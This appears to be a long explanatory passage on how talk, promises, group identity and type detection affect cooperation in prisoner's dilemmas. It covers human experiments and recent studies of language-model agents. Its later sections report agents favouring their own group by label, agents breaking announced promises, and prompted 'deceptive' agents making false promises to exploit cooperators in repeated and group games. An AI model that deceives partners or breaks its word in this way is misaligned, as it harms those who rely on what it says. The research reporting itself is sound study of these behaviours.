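Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 again. Suppose a player counts each of his partner's points as $w$ points of his own. With $w = 0$ he is selfish, and with $w = 1$ he cares about both players equally. His choices are then worth:

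| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 30 + 30w | 37w |
| He defects | 37 | 17 + 17w |

If he is sure that his partner will cooperate, cooperating is better when $30 + 30w > 37$, that is, when $w$ is above 7/30, or about 0.23. If he thinks his partner will cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is better when

$$p(30+30w) + (1-p)\,37w > 37p + (1-p)(17+17w), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{17-20w}{10+10w}.$$

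With $w = 0.5$, this gives the threshold of 7/15 found earlier. With $w = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.96, so he cooperates only if he is almost certain that his partner will. A conversation that raises $w$ from 0 to 0.2 does not change his choice, because he would still exploit a partner who was certain to cooperate.

This differs in two ways from the inner penalty $k$ for defecting on a cooperator, which promises raise. First, a player with $w$ above 0.85 cooperates even with a partner who is certain to defect, because he values his partner's 37 points more than the 17 points each of them would otherwise get. No value of $k$ has that effect, since $k$ applies only when the partner cooperates. Second, making all payoffs ten times larger weakens the effect of a fixed $k$ but not that of $w$.

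Talk might also make people more confident that members of their group will cooperate, which raises $p$ without changing $w$. In *Social identification effects in social dilemmas*, De Cremer and Van Vugt (1999) consider two rival explanations of why people who identify with a group cooperate more: greater trust, which raises $p$, and what they call a transformation of goals, which changes $w$.

### Groups made from almost nothing

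In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided people into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, or whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots on a screen. Group members never met. Each person divided money between two others, knowing only which group each of the two belonged to. People systematically gave more to members of their own group.

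These became known as minimal group experiments. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, list the usual conditions: groups are formed randomly or on a trivial basis, members have no contact, everyone is anonymous, and choices don't affect the chooser's own earnings. A social dilemma never meets the last condition, because cooperating always lowers the chooser's own earnings.

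When choices cost people money, group labels alone have had mixed results. Chen and Li describe one set of prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people cooperated as much with the other minimal group as with their own, and favoured their own only when the experimenters made the groups more prominent. In a repeated public goods game, calling people a team did not overcome self-interest, but solving a problem together raised cooperation. Members of Swiss Army platoons, which are real groups, cooperated more with their own platoon.

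Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari tested whether people favour their group because they expect something back. In a prisoner's dilemma where both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders. The difference disappeared when people believed they were moving first and their partner would respond. A first mover can hope to influence the partner directly, and so has less need to rely on shared group membership. If people had cared more about members of their own group, the order of moves shouldn't have removed the difference, so the result points to $p$ more than to $w$.

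Chen and Li found evidence for $w$ by estimating how much weight people put on a partner's payoff in 24 games, most of which asked them to trade off their own money against the partner's. People who were ahead of their partner showed 47 percent more concern for a member of their own group than for an outsider, and people who were behind showed 93 percent less envy of a group member. Participants were also 19 percent more likely to reward a group member's good behaviour and 13 percent less likely to punish bad behaviour.

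A player who defects on a cooperator ends up far ahead, so the 47 percent figure is the relevant one for a dilemma. If someone gives an outsider a weight of 0.2 (an illustrative number), he would give a member of his own group about 0.29. That is just enough to matter in the game above, but only if he believes his partner is at least 86 percent likely to cooperate. In several treatments, group members had also chatted online about paintings before the games, so they sometimes shared more than a label.

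### An experiment that moved the money to another group

Robyn Dawes, John Orbell and Alphons van de Kragt argued that discussion raises cooperation because it creates a group. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) describes ten years of their experiments. In one of them, an experimenter picked five members of a nine-person group by lot. Each of the five could keep $5 or give it up, and each earned a $10 bonus only if the other four gave. Giving therefore cost a person $5 whatever the others did. After discussion, 24 of 25 people gave, compared with 28 percent without discussion.

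That result shows how strongly discussion can affect cooperation, but it doesn't explain why. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes tried to explain it with an experiment published in 1988. They divided 14 strangers at random into two groups of seven in separate rooms. Each person could keep $6 or give it away, and giving it away paid $2 to each of six other people. If everyone gave, everyone earned $12.

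Some groups first heard that the money would go to people in their own room, and others that it would go to the other room. Half of the groups then had up to ten minutes to discuss what to do. Three minutes before the decision, the experimenters told some groups that the money would go to the other room after all, or stay in their own. These are the shares of people who gave:

| First told that gifts go to | Gifts actually go to | No discussion | After discussion |
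|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 38% | 79% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 29% |

Caporael and colleagues conclude that discussion increases giving only to one's own group, which fits the first and last rows. This counts against the idea that discussion makes people follow their conscience in general, because conscience should also make them more generous to strangers outside the group.

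The rows with a switch fit group identity less well. Groups that had discussed giving to each other, and then learned that outsiders would get the money, still gave almost twice as often as groups that hadn't talked. They may have felt bound by what they had agreed. Groups where the money unexpectedly stayed in the room had also talked for ten minutes, which should have made them feel like a group, but they gave less than groups that hadn't talked. Each figure comes from 56 people, so that last difference could be chance, but there is no sign of the increase that group identity predicts.

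Comparing the first and last rows doesn't separate the effect of identity from that of promises either. People have an obvious reason to exchange promises when they expect to benefit from each other's gifts, but not when their gifts go to another room, because nobody present can offer them anything in return.

Caporael and colleagues also use group identity to explain why people failed to cooperate. Five strangers each had $5, and if all five gave it up, each received $10. Without discussion, only 64 percent gave, and none of the five groups succeeded. The researchers suggest that people lacked the trust that comes with belonging to a group. But giving had the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four others would give was above one half. At the observed rate it was about 17 percent (0.64 to the fourth power), so doubt about the others is enough to explain the result. This was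 a coordination problem, and discussion could have solved it without making anyone care about the group.

### Whether promises explain the effect of discussion

Other evidence also favours promises over group identity as the reason discussion increases cooperation. Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland found that discussion helped just as much when a person's cooperation did the group little good. Irrelevant talk has had little effect in most experiments, although it should also bring people closer.

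*A stranger in a strange land* (Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa, 2024) provides the most direct comparison. It used Vanberg's partner-switching game but also randomly assigned participants to a Red or a Blue group. Participants shared more with members of their own group. Chatting increased sharing both within and between groups, but the gap remained. If talk worked by making people see outsiders as members of their own group, the gap should have narrowed.

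Mutual promises had a larger effect between people of different colours, who then shared about as much as people of the same colour. Charness and colleagues also found signs that people's reasons for keeping promises differed. Within a group, people kept promises mainly when they thought their partner was counting on them, as guilt aversion predicts. Between groups, they seemed to keep their word for its own sake.

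*Beyond Colors* (Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni, 2025) later studied groups that exist outside the laboratory, using 384 Italian and international students at a university in Rome. Chatting alone did not reduce favouritism or significantly increase sharing, but mutual promises did both. This experiment and the one with colours, like Vanberg's game, are not quite social dilemmas, but they separate talk from promises better than the older group discussions did.

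The effect of promises may itself depend on group identity. A promise to someone in one's own group might carry more weight or seem more believable. Charness and colleagues estimated that people would give up 0.58 tokens to do what others consider appropriate, but 2.10 tokens if the partner belonged to their group. In an earlier experiment by Dawes and colleagues, where discussion groups chose who should contribute, 70 percent of the contributors explained their choice by "the group's decision". Hardly any mentioned fairness or their own gain. Their explanation seems to reflect group feeling, though someone keeping an agreement might say the same.

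Some evidence also suggests that working together can increase cooperation without any promise about the dilemma. *Encouraging cooperation* (2008) had people hold unrelated discussions before a prisoner's dilemma. Minimal groups produced only weak solidarity. Cooperation increased when the discussion required people to coordinate on a separate task with real consequences. The paper attributes this increase to the task bringing cooperative norms to mind.

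Group identity does influence people, but it probably explains less of the effect of discussion than promises do. It may matter most by making promises easier to trust.

### Labels divide groups of agents

Language-model agents also favour their own group in a minimal group experiment. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents in two arbitrary groups divided points between two others. Every option that gave one of the two more gave the other less. The agents tended to favour their own group with all three types of payoff table.

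The preference disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only if they believe they are dealing with people. They report that the preference could return when the agents doubted that the other group was human. One line of text can therefore change whom an agent treats as part of its group, and a false line could lead it to treat a person as an outsider.

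Favouritism of this kind can also hurt agents' joint work. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, such as Gemma and Qwen, into two voting games. In one, the agents had to elect a leader with three quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to agree on whom to remove, one at a time, until only a few were left. The agents succeeded or failed together, and none gained by supporting a particular family. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

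The researchers then looked at which agents followed each other's votes. When agents could see every agent's model family, they split into clusters by family. When the family names were false, the clusters mostly followed the false names rather than the real models. Arbitrary colour labels also produced clusters. Clusters formed in all 24 experiments with true or false family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

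Labels lowered the groups' success rate from 96 to 81 percent. Groups with labels also needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) to reach a decision.

The agents may have formed factions without caring more about their own family. These games have no right answer, but agents still have to choose somebody, and a visible label is an easy way to narrow the choice. For example, they could agree to remove the blue agents first. Del Giudice and colleagues found the same pattern when the elected leader had to answer difficult science questions, but that version used the same election.

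Favouritism also depended on labels in *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents invented personal descriptions and had two of them recommend wrong answers to another. The agent receiving the recommendations accepted a wrong answer more often from the one whose description resembled its own. When the researchers removed the descriptions but kept the answers, this difference almost disappeared.

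### What remains when giving has a cost

None of those choices required the agent to give anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows how much that matters. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups first divided points among themselves for ten rounds. They could see who had given what to whom, but they exchanged no messages. Each agent then made separate test decisions about one member of its own group and one member of the other group. In one version, it had to split ten points between them. In the other, it could also keep points for itself.

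The table shows favouritism in points out of ten, calculated as what the agent gave its own group minus what it gave the other group. The third column of figures shows how much the ten rounds of history added to the effect of the label. For the last two columns, Chen replaced the real history with an invented one and hid the labels in the test decision.

| Model | Label only, free | Label only, costly | Added by history, costly | Own group seen favouring itself | Own group seen favouring the other |
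|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

For most models, a bare group label had a large effect when giving was free and a much smaller one when it wasn't. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a clear effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Seeing how their group had behaved affected the agents more than the label did. On 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, this history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points, and the agents also favoured strangers who carried the group's label.

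The invented histories are the best evidence about the mechanism. Agents that had seen everybody split equally hardly favoured anyone. Agents that had seen their own group favour the other group also favoured the other group, on all 18 models. A person who cares about his group shouldn't start favouring outsiders just because his fellow members do. Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have observed and use the group label to decide which strangers to apply it to.

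Personal reputation could outweigh group membership. In one invented history, each group favoured itself, but the agent's groupmate had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look impartial in the first three columns, where they started with equal splits and so saw only equal splits. But they copied a biased group as soon as they saw one. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group, though it mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own.

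The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of history on several of the smaller and mid-sized models, but the nine stronger models showed the effect with every wording.

If an agent's apparent group feeling is really imitation, the agent may cooperate in a group of cooperators but free ride in a group of free riders, because it has no concern for the group's interest.

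### When the opponent is said to be a copy

A model's own name is perhaps the strongest label it could share with another agent. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested its effect in a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, each agent received 10 points, and every point it contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or as the same model. Calling it the same model was false in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B.

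Some prompts told both agents to put collective welfare first, and others told both to maximise their own payoff. The figures show how much the average contribution changed when the agents believed that they were playing themselves:

| Model | Cooperative prompt | Cooperative prompt, reworded | Selfish prompt | Selfish prompt, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
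| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the original prompts, sharing a name with the opponent made cooperative agents give less and selfish agents give more, whereas group identity would predict more giving in both cases. The agents may instead have used the name to guess what kind of opponent they faced. If they expected a capable reasoner, selfish agents might have hoped for mutual cooperation, while cooperative agents might have worried about being outwitted. Long and Teplica suggest a similar explanation, but the agents rarely wrote about such reasoning.

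The effects mostly shrank to half a point or less with the reworded prompts, but the researchers also stopped asking for reasons and repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated the repetition as a hint, and in one game it remarked on "the SEVENTH reminder". Some of the original effect may have been a reaction to the reminders.

In the third study, four real copies of a model played together, all with the same prompt. Telling them that the others were copies had different effects on different models. Cooperative Claude Sonnet 4 agents gave up to 2.5 points more, the opposite of the first result. Selfish Qwen3 agents also gave more, selfish Llama agents gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

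### What "we" could mean for copies

Two copies of an AI agent that read the same prompt will probably make similar choices, so each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

Suppose an agent believes that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$. In the game with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, cooperating is worth $30q$, since it earns nothing if the partner differs. Defecting is worth $17q + 37(1-q)$. Cooperating is better if

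$$30q > 37 - 20q, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{37}{50} = 0.74.$$

This agent is entirely selfish ($w = 0$ and $k = 0$) but still cooperates if it is at least three quarters sure that its partner will match its choice. That fits Kundu and colleagues' finding that most models cooperated with a partner described as identical.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument is sound. One objection is that an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything. Defecting earns more whatever the copy does, so an agent that counts only the consequences it causes should defect. The reply is that both copies will follow whichever argument they find convincing, and copies that accept the objection earn 17 each instead of 30. Copies are therefore more likely to make the same choice, but that choice may be to defect. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents in groups of their own kind all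 defected by ordering the expensive dish.

People reason somewhat similarly. Caporael and colleagues cite evidence that people use their own choice to predict others' choices, so contributors expect more contributions than non-contributors do. But strangers are much less alike than copies, and a person who relied on a match of 74 percent would often be wrong.

An agent that cooperates with its copy only because it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's choice would stop cooperating in some situations where an agent motivated by group feeling would continue. The simplest is a game in which one player moves first. If the second player has already seen its copy cooperate, its own choice is no longer evidence about that move. A selfish agent then defects and takes 37 instead of 30. An agent with $w = 0.5$ still cooperates, because cooperating is worth 45 to it and defecting is worth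 37. Experimenters could easily use this difference to find out which motive a model has.

Copies of a model are also less alike when their instructions differ. Two copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller share a name but have different prompts and goals. Even copies with identical prompts can start to differ after a few messages, because developers usually set models to generate text partly at random. Talk might help by revealing that both agents have the same instructions, but any agent can claim to be a copy, and talk might also make the agents less alike.

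### Talk or labels

Labels can divide agents into groups, but nobody has shown that talking turns agents into a group. The closest evidence is from the voting games, where agents in unlabelled groups exchanged messages every round and didn't form factions along family lines. They may have come to treat everyone present as one group, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no outsiders and no reward for selfishness. Neither Chen's experiment nor Long and Teplica's included talk; Chen's agents saw each other's gifts, and Long and Teplica's saw only contributions.

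The best current guess is that how an agent behaves in a group depends less on conversation than on what it sees the group do. The agent might treat a message such as "our team always shares" as evidence of how the group behaves, or ignore it until it sees someone share.

An operator can also rule out group identity in advance by instructing agents to maximise their own points, which sets $w$ to zero as well as $k$. Copies can still cooperate under that instruction, because their reason for cooperating is selfish.

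The 1988 experiment would work well with agents. Two groups could talk separately about a costly gift, and the experimenter could then change which group receives it. If talking made the agents care about their group, they should give more to their own members even if they had discussed giving to outsiders. If they were only keeping an agreement, they should give as agreed, whoever gets the money. In another version, each agent could read another group's discussion instead of taking part in one, to test whether agents must take part in a discussion for it to affect their giving.

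## Judging whether a partner will cooperate

A conversation can also help a player judge whether the partner is the cooperating kind, which economists call type detection.

In type detection, a player judges which partners are likely to cooperate, whereas in coordination the players settle on a plan. Type detection makes him more confident about some partners and less confident about others, so it can also lead him to defect on someone he would otherwise have trusted.

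In the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, suppose 60 percent of people have an inner penalty $k$ of 14 for defecting on a cooperator. These conditional cooperators cooperate if they think the partner's chance of cooperating is above 17/24, or about 0.71. The other 40 percent are selfish and always defect. Without talk, a conditional cooperator can expect at most 60 percent of partners to cooperate, which is below the threshold, so everybody defects.

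Suppose each player can now tell the other "I'll cooperate". All the conditional cooperators do so, but half of the selfish players are unwilling to lie. Out of 100 people, 80 make the statement and 60 of those mean it. That is 75 percent, which is above the threshold, so conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone who made the statement. Cooperation rises from zero to 48 percent of all choices (0.6 × 0.8). If every selfish player lies, the share who mean it stays at 60 percent, below the threshold, and nobody cooperates, so type detection works only if some defectors reveal themselves.

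### Splitting up the effect of a two-minute talk

He and colleagues designed their Amsterdam experiment to measure how much of talk's effect comes from type detection, how much from commitment and how much from reduced social distance. They paired 334 participants from two separate rooms, and each pair played the prisoner's dilemma once. The pairs differed in what they could do before choosing:

| Treatment | Contact before the choice | Cooperation | Average belief that the partner cooperates | How much higher the belief was for real cooperators |
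|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 21% | 34 | 6 points |
| Silent | 10 seconds, no communication | 24% | 37 | 2 points |
| Restricted | 2 minutes of talk, no promises | 43% | 55 | 16 points |
| Unrestricted | 2 minutes of free talk | 77% | 70 | 37 points |

The beliefs are on a scale from 0 to 100, and participants reported them after meeting their partner.

Baseline pairs also met in silence for 10 seconds, but only after they had chosen. People in both the first two treatments therefore knew their partner would see them, so concern for reputation can't explain a difference between the treatments. The 3-point difference in cooperation wasn't significant, and the researchers found no evidence that reduced social distance matters. They suspect that Bohnet and Frey found an effect of silent meetings because the anonymous players in that experiment never met.

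In the Restricted treatment, people could say anything that would not become a lie under either choice, so they could not say "I promise to choose X" even if they meant it. This kind of talk raised cooperation by 19 points compared with a silent meeting, and allowing promises raised it by another 34.

A promise can make the person who gives it more willing to cooperate, and it can also make their partner more confident that they will. To separate these effects, He and colleagues plotted how often people cooperated against how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. The results were nearly the same in the three treatments without promises, where people mostly cooperated if they expected their partner to and mostly defected if they didn't. In the Unrestricted treatment, which did have promises, people cooperated more at any given level of belief.

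The researchers then used the curve from the other three treatments to predict how often people in the Unrestricted treatment would have cooperated, given their beliefs, if their promises had not bound them. The predicted rate was 62.4 percent, and the actual rate was 14.6 points higher. The researchers attributed those 14.6 points, or 26 percent of the total 56-point gain, to commitment and the other 74 percent to type detection.

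These percentages come from the 2015 working paper. The abstract of the version that He and colleagues published in 2017 gives no percentages but keeps the ranking, with type detection first, commitment also important, and no evidence for social distance.

The researchers excluded 58 people, mostly for breaking the rules. Some silent pairs had formed an X with their hands to signal cooperation, and 13 pairs in the Restricted treatment had made promises anyway. With everyone included, the cooperation rates are 21, 33, 40 and 79 percent, so the exclusions mainly affect the result for the silent meetings.

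### What the larger share includes

The 74 percent includes every gain that came through beliefs, and judging whether a partner will cooperate is only one way beliefs can change. Free talk left people about twice as optimistic on average as people in the Baseline treatment. A shared plan that reassured everyone would have the same effect, and the design doesn't separate out coordination. Even in the Restricted treatment, people could point out that both would earn 8 euros if both cooperated, since that is true whatever they actually choose.

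The figure also includes part of the effect of promises. If Anna trusts Ben because she thinks he'll keep his word, her greater optimism is counted as type detection, even though it depends on his promise. When the effect is measured by what people were allowed to say, promises account for 34 of the 56 points. This matters for predictions about AI agents, because readers who see three quarters of the effect credited to type detection might conclude that agents could do well without keeping promises.

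People could tell cooperators from defectors to some extent. After free talk, their belief that a partner would cooperate was 37 points higher for partners who went on to cooperate than for those who defected. After restricted talk, the difference was 16 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

People reported these beliefs after making their own choice, so defectors may have claimed to expect defection to justify their own. He and colleagues answer that beliefs made up for this purpose would not have predicted what the partner did. That is a good answer for restricted talk, where partners' choices were almost unrelated, but not for free talk, where 82 percent of pairs made the same choice and people who simply assumed their partner would act like them were usually right.

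The partner's sex and attractiveness made no measurable difference to people's beliefs about whether the partner would cooperate, but those beliefs were 34 points higher when both players had promised to. Promises were also a good guide to behavior. Of the 61 people who made one, 54 cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none.

The researchers also classified people as selfish or social by how they divided money in a separate task. In the Baseline treatment, social people were 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate than selfish people with similar characteristics, but after free talk the difference was 14 points. People were therefore probably detecting an intention their partner formed during the conversation, more than a fixed character.

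### How well people predict strangers

In Frank, Gilovich and Regan's (1993) classic experiment, groups of three students talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each other afterwards. They could make non-binding promises. After talking, they predicted each other's choices. Brosig (2002) ran a similar experiment with pairs who talked for ten minutes. In both experiments, participants predicted better than chance. Telling participants about the game before they talk makes prediction harder in one way, because it gives those who plan to defect a reason to appear cooperative.

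Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, pooled these two experiments with one by Reed and co-authors and three of their own. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds of predicting it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means predictions are no better than chance.

| Experiment | Time to talk | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
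|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, reanalysed | 10 minutes | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six experiments pooled | | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

With a ratio of 2.19, someone who predicts cooperation from half of the defectors would predict it from about 69 percent of the cooperators, which is useful but far from reliable. The researchers left out people who openly said they would defect, whose partners always predicted it correctly, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher. The results differ a lot between experiments. Study 1, which found no effect, had the largest groups. Study 3, which had the highest ratio, was the only one in which players learned each other's choices afterwards.

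Observers who don't take part are worse at predicting cooperation. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012), people estimated how likely contestants on a television show were to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Their estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, but they correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who volunteered a promise.

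*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) provides the main evidence against type detection. In the study, 105 students talked in threes for ten minutes without knowing that a game would follow. They then played a prisoner's dilemma with each partner and guessed whether each had cooperated with them. They were right in 109 of 206 guesses, compared with the 108.1 expected by chance. People who watched the conversations on video did little or no better.

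Students' guesses about whether a partner would cooperate matched their own choice towards that partner in 87 percent of cases. They seem to have based their guesses on their own behaviour rather than on anything they noticed about the partner. Once the researchers accounted for this, students expected slightly more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits, perhaps because such people can be charming.

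This null result doesn't fully contradict the earlier ones. The participants hadn't heard of the game when they talked, so they had no intentions about it to detect. The experiment is evidence against the idea that people can judge a stranger's general character from small talk. People who know about the game can discuss it, and what they say about it is more informative.

People can badly misjudge whether a partner will cooperate. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an experiment in which people could reject partners. They rejected those who intended to cooperate more often than those who intended to defect.

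### Why cues have to be hard to fake

If defectors can easily copy a sign of cooperation, they will, and the sign stops being informative. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer theorized that emotions solve this problem, because the sympathy that makes someone generous also shows in their face and voice and is hard to fake.

Manson and colleagues point out a weakness in this theory. If looking sympathetic brings rewards, evolution should favour defectors who can look sympathetic with little effort, so the signal shouldn't stay reliable. They cite work suggesting that an arms race between deceivers and sceptics could instead lead to frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. The modest accuracy that Sparks and colleagues found would fit this mixture.

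Reluctance to lie also discourages people from deceiving a partner, even in written messages. In Kirchsteiger and colleagues' experiment, some defectors passed up the chance to make a false promise in writing.

A reader also needs to respond to the right cues. In *Promises and lies* (Chen and Houser, 2016), observers judged handwritten messages from a trust game and placed more trust in longer messages and in those they regarded as promises. Writing probably conveys less information than talking face to face. Manson and colleagues describe an experiment by David DeSteno and co-authors in which strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online.

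The same team had a humanoid robot make four gestures that had correlated with selfish choices in people: crossing its arms, leaning back, touching its hands and touching its face. People who saw these gestures while talking to the robot expected less generosity from it than people who saw it make other gestures. An operator controlled the gestures, so people evidently read human cues in a machine even when the cues reveal nothing about what it will do.

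### What an agent's text reveals

Type detection can transfer to language-model agents only if partners differ in their willingness to cooperate and their messages reflect that difference. Deceivers must also be unable or unwilling to copy cooperators' messages, and the agent reading the messages must act on what it learns.

Agents certainly differ, both from model to model and, because of their instructions, between copies of one model.

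An agent's style is much less connected to its choices than a person's is. When a person speaks warmly and then makes a choice, the same feelings influence both, at least to some extent. An agent's friendly, fluent style comes mostly from its training, while a single line in its prompt can determine whether it cooperates. Its operator can change that line without changing how the agent sounds, so a partner who recognises the model still doesn't know its instructions.

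Little also seems to deter agents from copying a cooperator's messages, given how readily the models in Shi and colleagues' experiments broke their announcements. Chen and Houser's observers trusted longer messages, but a model can write a longer or more thoughtful message in a few seconds, so length is no evidence that an agent is sincere.

An agent that cares only about its own points gains nothing from knowing whether its assigned partner in a one-shot dilemma is a cooperator, because it will defect either way. If it could choose its partners, it would use that information to find cooperators and exploit them. Detecting a cooperator helps both sides only if the agent has a reason to cooperate with one, such as an aversion to defecting or the prospect of further rounds.

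### Honest and deceptive agents in repeated play

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested what messages reveal when instructions alone create the types. All their agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and each had one of three personas:

- A neutral agent simply tried to maximise its payoff.
- A benevolent agent cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and didn't wish to deceive, but would defend its score against exploitation.
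- A deceptive agent cared more about its own payoff and could consider misleading its opponent.

Agents didn't know their partner's persona. They played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents received 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it received 5 and its partner received 0. The software reversed 10 percent of choices at random, so a cooperative agent sometimes appeared to defect. Every pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent sent one sentence per round after choosing its action.

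The researchers measured in bits how much a message reduced uncertainty about its sender's next action. One bit is enough to predict the outcome of a fair coin toss. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits, those from neutral agents 0.49, and those from deceptive agents only 0.02. If the sender had two equally likely actions, a reader could use a 0.5-bit message to predict the right one about 89 percent of the time, and a 0.02-bit message about 58 percent of the time.

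Deceptive agents promised cooperation in most of their messages, whether they were about to cooperate or defect, and broke 84 percent of those promises. Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of theirs, and benevolent agents broke none. So this model was mostly honest unless its prompt invited deception. Shi and colleagues found otherwise with larger models told to maximise payoff.

But an agent reading a message doesn't know which persona wrote it. A deceiver and an honest agent can make a promise in the same words, and a researcher can see the difference in how informative their messages are only by sorting them by persona. An agent can do something similar only by comparing its partner's earlier promises with what the partner then did.

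Messages made neutral agents more forgiving. After mutual defection, their probability of returning to cooperation was 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If these rates were constant, an agent would take about eleven rounds on average to return without messages and four or five with them. In one game without messages, two neutral agents kept retaliating out of step and ended up defecting until the end. In a game with messages, two rounds of mutual defection ended after one agent wrote that it hoped both could cooperate from then on.

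Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to tell an honest mistake from exploitation, which would be type detection. It could also be coordination, since announcing the next move is enough to get two retaliating agents cooperating again. Separating the two explanations would require showing that neutral agents became more forgiving towards honest partners than towards deceptive ones, but the figure of 0.22 isn't broken down by partner.

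Deceivers did badly in pairs. A deceptive agent earned 1.69 points per round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents earned 2.33 each. In a simulated population where personas that earned more became more common, deceivers could take over and stay dominant in 26 percent of cases without messages, but they died out when there were messages.

### When cooperators can't shut out a deceiver

The outcome was different in the group game, where four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round, every agent either harvested or cleaned. Harvesters split the apples, and cleaners got nothing. Too much waste reduced the harvest for everybody. Waste increased by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners were enough to keep it stable.

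These are the points that each agent earned per round when one deceptive agent joined three others:

| Group | Deceiver, no messages | Deceiver, messages | Each partner, no messages | Each partner, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent partners | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral partners | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

When the deceiver played with benevolent partners, messages raised the group's total from 10.18 to 11.27 points, but the deceiver's own score rose by more than that, so its partners' combined score fell. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested. Its partners cleaned more often than they did without messages and left more apples for the deceiver.

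The games differ in what a player can do about a deceiver. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating with a deceiver cuts the deceiver's payoff from 5 to 1, raises its own from 0 to 1 and hurts nobody else. In a group, an agent can't withhold its contribution from only one member. In the public goods game from Brown, three players might give 10 dollars each while a fourth gives nothing. If one contributor then stops giving, the free rider and the other two contributors each lose 4 dollars. In the apple game, an agent that stops cleaning also reduces its own future harvests.

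The partners could see that the deceiver kept harvesting, because the prompt listed what each agent had done in earlier rounds. They kept cleaning because the apples would otherwise have run out, so lack of information wasn't the main problem. Even identifying each agent's type perfectly would have helped them little without a way to exclude or punish the deceiver, as people at Brown could.

Messages gave an advantage to the newcomer that was willing to lie, but not to every newcomer. When a neutral agent joined three benevolent ones, its payoff fell from 4.03 without messages to 1.50 with them, while each partner's payoff rose from 1.72 to 2.39.

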